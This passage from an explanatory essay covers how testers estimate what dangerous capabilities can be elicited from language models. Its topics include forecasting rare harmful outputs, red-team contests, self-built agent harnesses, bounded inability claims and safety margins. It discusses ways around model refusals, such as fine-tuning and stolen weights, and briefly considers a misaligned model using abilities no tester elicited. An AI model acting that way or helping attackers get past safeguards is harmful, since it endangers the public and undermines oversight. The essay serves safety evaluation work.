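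However, this estimate is for new approaches, most of which may also fail. Applied directly to successes, it gives zero because the tester has seen none. The rule of three is safer here because it allows for successes that the tester missed by chance.

### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail score doesn't distinguish a strategy that nearly worked from one that had no chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead estimates the probability that each query will produce a harmful output. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the question is how high the probabilities would get in a much larger set of queries.

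Jones and colleagues approached this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In many distributions, the highest values follow a regular pattern even if the rest do not. The researchers converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score should fall in roughly a straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

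In practice, −log p for the best query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 queries has a 0.03% chance of success, so that −log p is 8, and the best of 1,000 has a 0.25% chance, so that it is 6. The factor is then 6/8, or 0.75. From these 1,000 queries, the tester can forecast that −log p for the best of 100,000 will be about 8 × 0.75^3, or 3.4, which is a 3.4% chance of success.

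Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

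These experiments mainly tested whether a model would give out information it had. A task like hacking a server may take hundreds of steps, and the tester can't easily estimate the probability of success without running the whole attack many times. If every run fails, every estimate is zero and there is no trend to extrapolate. The method therefore works best when the model already succeeds occasionally, so it helps least with the tasks a developer would most like to say the model can't do.

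### When users leave the testers' pool

The rule of three, the Good–Turing estimate and the extreme-value forecast all assume that users draw their queries from the same pool as the testers. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. They suggest collecting realistic queries through a small public trial, but acknowledge that the trial can't account for later changes and that malicious users may adapt their queries to the model.

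The assumption fails when users adopt new strategies. Suppose none of the tester's 200 strategies included a debugger. After release, someone builds a debugger for language models, 5% of users adopt it, and half of those users succeed. The success rate among all users is then at least 2.5%, above the tester's limit of 1.5%. If the tester had tried another 10,000 strategies without a debugger and they had all failed, the limit would have fallen to 0.03% and been more misleading.

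Users also stop experimenting and copy a working strategy once someone posts it, so a method that one person in 1,000 would have found can quickly become the usual one. The share of strategies that work then matters less than whether anyone will find one and post it.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) shows how little a finite test can reveal in the worst case, where a system's behavior on one task reveals nothing about its behavior on any other. However well a tester chooses m tasks, the error in describing the whole system can be as large as half the share of use that falls on the untested tasks. That error is small if people mostly use the system for a few tasks, but no number of tests reduces it if use spreads evenly over an endless variety of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems rest on a similar assumption that tasks are unrelated, whereas a real model's behavior on one task does reveal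 something about its behavior on others.

### Letting models do the searching

Random draws waste effort on strategies nobody would expect to work. A program can instead propose a change to a prompt or scaffold, test it, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes agents that do this to their own scaffolds, making small changes in response to failures and checking that nothing else has broken.

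Such searches do well when software can grade each attempt. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for translating research-level theorems and proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The system alternated between rewriting the harness around an open-weight model and training the model inside it. The checks returned detailed error messages as well as scores, and the system discarded any new version that did no better on held-out tasks. The share of theorems it translated correctly within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. That gain comes from the harness and the training together, so it doesn't show how much a search over harnesses alone would have added.

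In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) kept the models fixed and had each one write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, starting from a nearly empty code repository. Each model then revised its harness twice, each time after reading a record of how it had done on five development games. The researchers ran all three versions on 20 other games that the model had received no feedback on. With nine combinations of model and reasoning effort and three attempts at each, they had 27 series of harnesses to compare.

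The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the development games but by only 2.8 on the held-out ones. The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on unfamiliar games. Held-out scores rose in 15 series and fell in 12. One harness that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote rose from 29 to 54, while another fell from 44 to 22 after the model reorganized its memory and cut spending from $31 to $7 per game.

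The models could have kept an earlier version but never did. If the researchers had picked the version with the best development score in each series, the average held-out gain would have been 4.5 points, with an interval entirely above zero. They thought of this rule only after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test. But it takes very little extra effort, and the *AIPROVER* system had a similar check built in.

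After two revisions, the harnesses that Claude Opus 5 built for itself averaged 40 on the held-out games. At the same reasoning effort, Opus 5 scored 100 on every public game in Tycho, a harness that people had helped to develop. Tycho's developers used all the public games to choose its design, so part of the difference may come from fitting those games. Even so, a tester who relied on the model's own search could have left an elicitation gap of up to 60 points. The gap was much smaller for GPT-6 Astra, whose self-built harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6, which suggests that automatic search improves with the model.

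Poor transfer to new games doesn't matter if the tester cares about only one task. A harness that works only on the practice server still shows that the model can break into that server, as long as the harness doesn't contain the solution. But testers mostly work with stand-ins, because they can't attack a real hospital. An attacker can keep adjusting the harness to the hospital's own network, and may do better there than tests on a stand-in suggest.

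### Paying strangers to search

People who build scaffolds together tend to overlook the same things. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research propose offering prizes to outsiders. They organized AI entries for two capture-the-flag contests in March 2025.

The first contest had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's own agents would solve about half of them. That agent solved 14, while four of the seven AI entries solved 19. One of those four was also Palisade's, an ordinary copy of Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of exercise. The best outside entries therefore outperformed one of Palisade's agents but only matched the other.

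They were more useful in the second contest, which had 62 challenges. An outside team called CAI solved 20, and Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade hadn't designed its harness for that. A report based only on Palisade's agents would have given a best score of five, a quarter of CAI's.

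Finding good entrants was hard. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 teams to the first contest, including nine security startups, and only two accepted, neither of them a startup. Among the teams that competed, CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and another entrant had spent 17, yet both solved 19 challenges. The challenges may have been too easy to separate them, but the result is a reason not to judge a search by the hours spent on it.

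A public contest also requires public access to the model, which the developer hasn't yet decided to allow. And nobody can offer a prize for the best plan for a biological weapon. Contests work better for models already on sale and for tasks with harmless substitutes. ARC Prize's competition for open-source solutions to ARC-AGI-3, which Faisal describes, keeps some games hidden so that entrants can't win by memorizing them. Its first interim award was $37,500, far less than the cost of training a frontier model.

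### Limiting the claim to an actor

Since no search can rule out every strategy, a developer can make a narrower claim, called a bounded inability claim, that a particular kind of actor won't find a strategy that works. For example, a developer might claim that two experienced programmers with $10,000 and six months could not use the model to take over a company's network.

Bounding the claim removes every strategy that the programmers couldn't build or didn't have the resources to run. It also accounts for how hard a strategy is to find. If one strange paragraph among the 10^500 would make the model succeed, the unbounded claim is false, but the bounded claim still holds unless the programmers have a way to find that paragraph.

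The claim has to include the number of such groups. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of finding a working strategy. The developer can be confident that any single group will fail, but if 1,000 groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is again 63%. If the groups share what they learn, they are closer to one large team with a much bigger budget, and testers should model them that way.

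Goemans and colleagues recommend a standard of this kind in their 2026 position paper on non-model gains. They describe a model's absolute ceiling as an increasingly elusive target and propose that developers instead ask what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. They concede that developers may still fail to anticipate everything such actors could do.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that the idea applies to misuse, where only the abilities that people can elicit matter, but not to a misaligned model acting on its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human tester has managed to elicit, and a cap on an attacker's budget gives no information about them.

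### When testers may stop

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says testers should aim to find the score that a motivated bad actor could plausibly reach. But it acknowledges that some way of improving the score will always remain, so there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done." One option it considers is for testers to put in more effort than an attacker would, after adjusting for the quality of that effort. The paper describes this as probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves the question open.

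This is candid, but it creates a problem for the bounded claim. When testers try less hard than the attacker, their failure is informative only if they have advantages that make up for the missing effort or leave a wide margin below the threshold.

METR's (2024) example guidelines for elicitation offer a more definite procedure. Testers sort each failure by how easily they could fix it. Refusals and bugs that cut off the instructions are spurious failures, which testers must fix. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea and nobody sees a remedy, the failure is real. Tradeoffs fall in between, such as a habit of careful checking that helps on one task but uses up the token budget on another.

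In METR's procedure, testers work on practice tasks until they have removed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep emerging. They then run a separate set of tasks and declare that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggested checking this by having another team try, and it described the procedure as informed guesswork that it had yet to test.

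By this standard, METR's own work on o1 was unfinished, since most of the remaining failures were probably spurious. Whether testers classify a failure as real or spurious also depends on what they know. METR lists trouble using earlier information as a real failure. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have that trouble on ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI's researchers found the fault in the harness, which METR would count as spurious. A team that stopped a week before that discovery could have signed the declaration honestly with a result that was off by 25 points.

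The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* is mostly about running the experiments well. The institute's researchers choose a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and work through prompting techniques that might help. They record the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, and any estimate of what the search has missed depends on that record. They also use elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A bounded claim needs a figure or a description for each of these three attributes.

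The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires state-of-the-art elicitation and methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to demand information and recall models were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A "state of the art" standard usefully rises as new strategies appear, so a test that was adequate in January may fall short by December. However, it doesn't protect against strategies that nobody has published yet.

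### Whether testers can outperform attackers

Barnett and Thiergart argue that when misuse testing finds no dangerous uses of a model, the result is reassuring only if the testers were better at finding such uses than any attacker would be. They think testers could be that good in principle, but that this is extremely unlikely with current testing.

The usual reply is that testers have tools that attackers lack, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this helps. Testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, fine-tune it on the dangerous task, and retry as often as they like without raising an alarm or losing their account.

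These advantages differ in value. Removing refusals only puts testers level with an attacker who has found a way around them. Fine-tuning is worth more, though mainly as a substitute for searching over prompts. Attackers have more time, since they can work for as long as the model is in use, and they can combine the model with others released later. They can also concentrate on a real target, and only one attacker has to succeed.

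The testers' advantages also depend on security. Anyone who steals the model's weights, or downloads them if the model is open-weight, can remove the refusals and fine-tune the model just as the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believe that determined governments could already steal a model's weights.

Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to be able to outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, whose abilities are secret and hard to estimate. A government with skilled hackers might not bother to elicit much from a model that is worse than they are. That changes once a model exceeds human experts or makes attacks cheap enough to run in huge numbers. The reply is therefore strongest for a closed model and unskilled attackers over a few months, and much weaker for a well-funded state over several years.

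### A safety margin, worked through

A safety margin allows for elicitation strategies that testers have missed and those that others will invent. In METR's (2024) example protocol, developers raise the tested score to account for expected later gains, then compare it with the danger threshold. METR also wants the whole confidence interval, not just the score, to be below the threshold. If it isn't, the developer has to run more tests or treat the model as dangerous.

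If a failed attack on the company would raise an alarm, the two programmers with $10,000 and six months get only one try. In this example, the developer sets the threshold at a 50% chance of success. The testers pick their best strategy within that budget and run it 100 more times on a realistic copy of such a company's network, where it succeeds 18 times.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Tested score | 18% |
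| Top of the 95% confidence interval | 27% |
| After adding 5 points for cheaper tokens | 32% |
| After adding 16 points for better scaffolds | 48% |
| Danger threshold | 50% |

The 5 points are based on the assumptions that token prices halve in six months, so the same money buys twice as many tokens, and that each doubling raises the score about as much as in the AI Security Institute's example of a model improving with a larger budget. The 16 points are the most that METR's 2024 study of scaffolds for GPT-4 could plausibly support. The adjusted score is 2 points below the threshold, so the developer can make the claim.

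The claim also needs an expiry date. If prices halve again in the following six months, the adjusted score will be 53%, so the developer has to test again before then. Some events should trigger a new test sooner:

- An outside team beats the testers' best score with the same model by more than a few points.
- Token prices fall faster than expected.
- A new tool or partner model does something that none of the tested strategies could.
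- Someone steals the weights, or the developer starts selling fine-tuning access.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch public leaderboards, code repositories and social media to notice the first of these. METR (2025) includes safety margins and defined trigger points for testing in an example safety framework based on the EU code. A new test is useful only if the developer can act on the result. The developer of a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw access, but an open-weight model can't be recalled, so the original allowance has to last for as long as anyone might use the model.

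The threshold depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If the programmers had an 18% chance of taking over each of ten separate companies, they would have an 86% chance of taking over at least one. A developer worried about that would need a much lower threshold, and this model would already exceed it.

### What evidence the allowance would need

The 16 points for scaffolds is the least reliable number in the example, because it comes from one team's work on a 2023 model, using tasks that mostly had nothing to do with hacking. If the testers' scaffold had a defect like the one in the ARC-AGI-3 harness, a gain of 25 points would be more realistic, and the adjusted score would be 57%. No margin could have covered a gain as large as Project Naptime's. Adding the two gains separately may also underestimate their combined effect, since a better scaffold can make extra tokens more useful.

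A well-founded allowance for what a search missed would be based on how much earlier models' scores improved after release. This would require a record comparing the developer's best score at release, for each of many models, with the best score anyone obtained from the same model six and twelve months later. The tasks would have to resemble the dangerous ones, and the later strategies would have to fit the same budget. The record would also need to include models that never improved, which published reports tend to leave out.

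Only a long record would justify much confidence. Suppose that in 20 earlier cases no model gained more than 21 points, the total allowance in the example. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, larger gains could still occur in up to 14% of cases. Lowering that bound below 5% would take 59 cases without an exception. Even then, the bound would apply to the next model only if it behaved like the earlier ones, and newer models have already proved better than their predecessors at using extra tokens.

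The allowance should also depend on how the model fails. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model with partial skill at each part of a dangerous task might learn the rest while working on it, from examples or from its own mistakes. A model that completes 30 of 32 steps in a network attack needs a wider margin than one that stops at the third step, even if both score zero for completed attacks.

Developers could build much of this record themselves by running their older models in each important new scaffold. They have the weights and the original test results, and they can include models that outsiders have lost interest in. This would take far more work than adding 16 points to a score, but it would give developers a measured rate of later gains instead of a guess.
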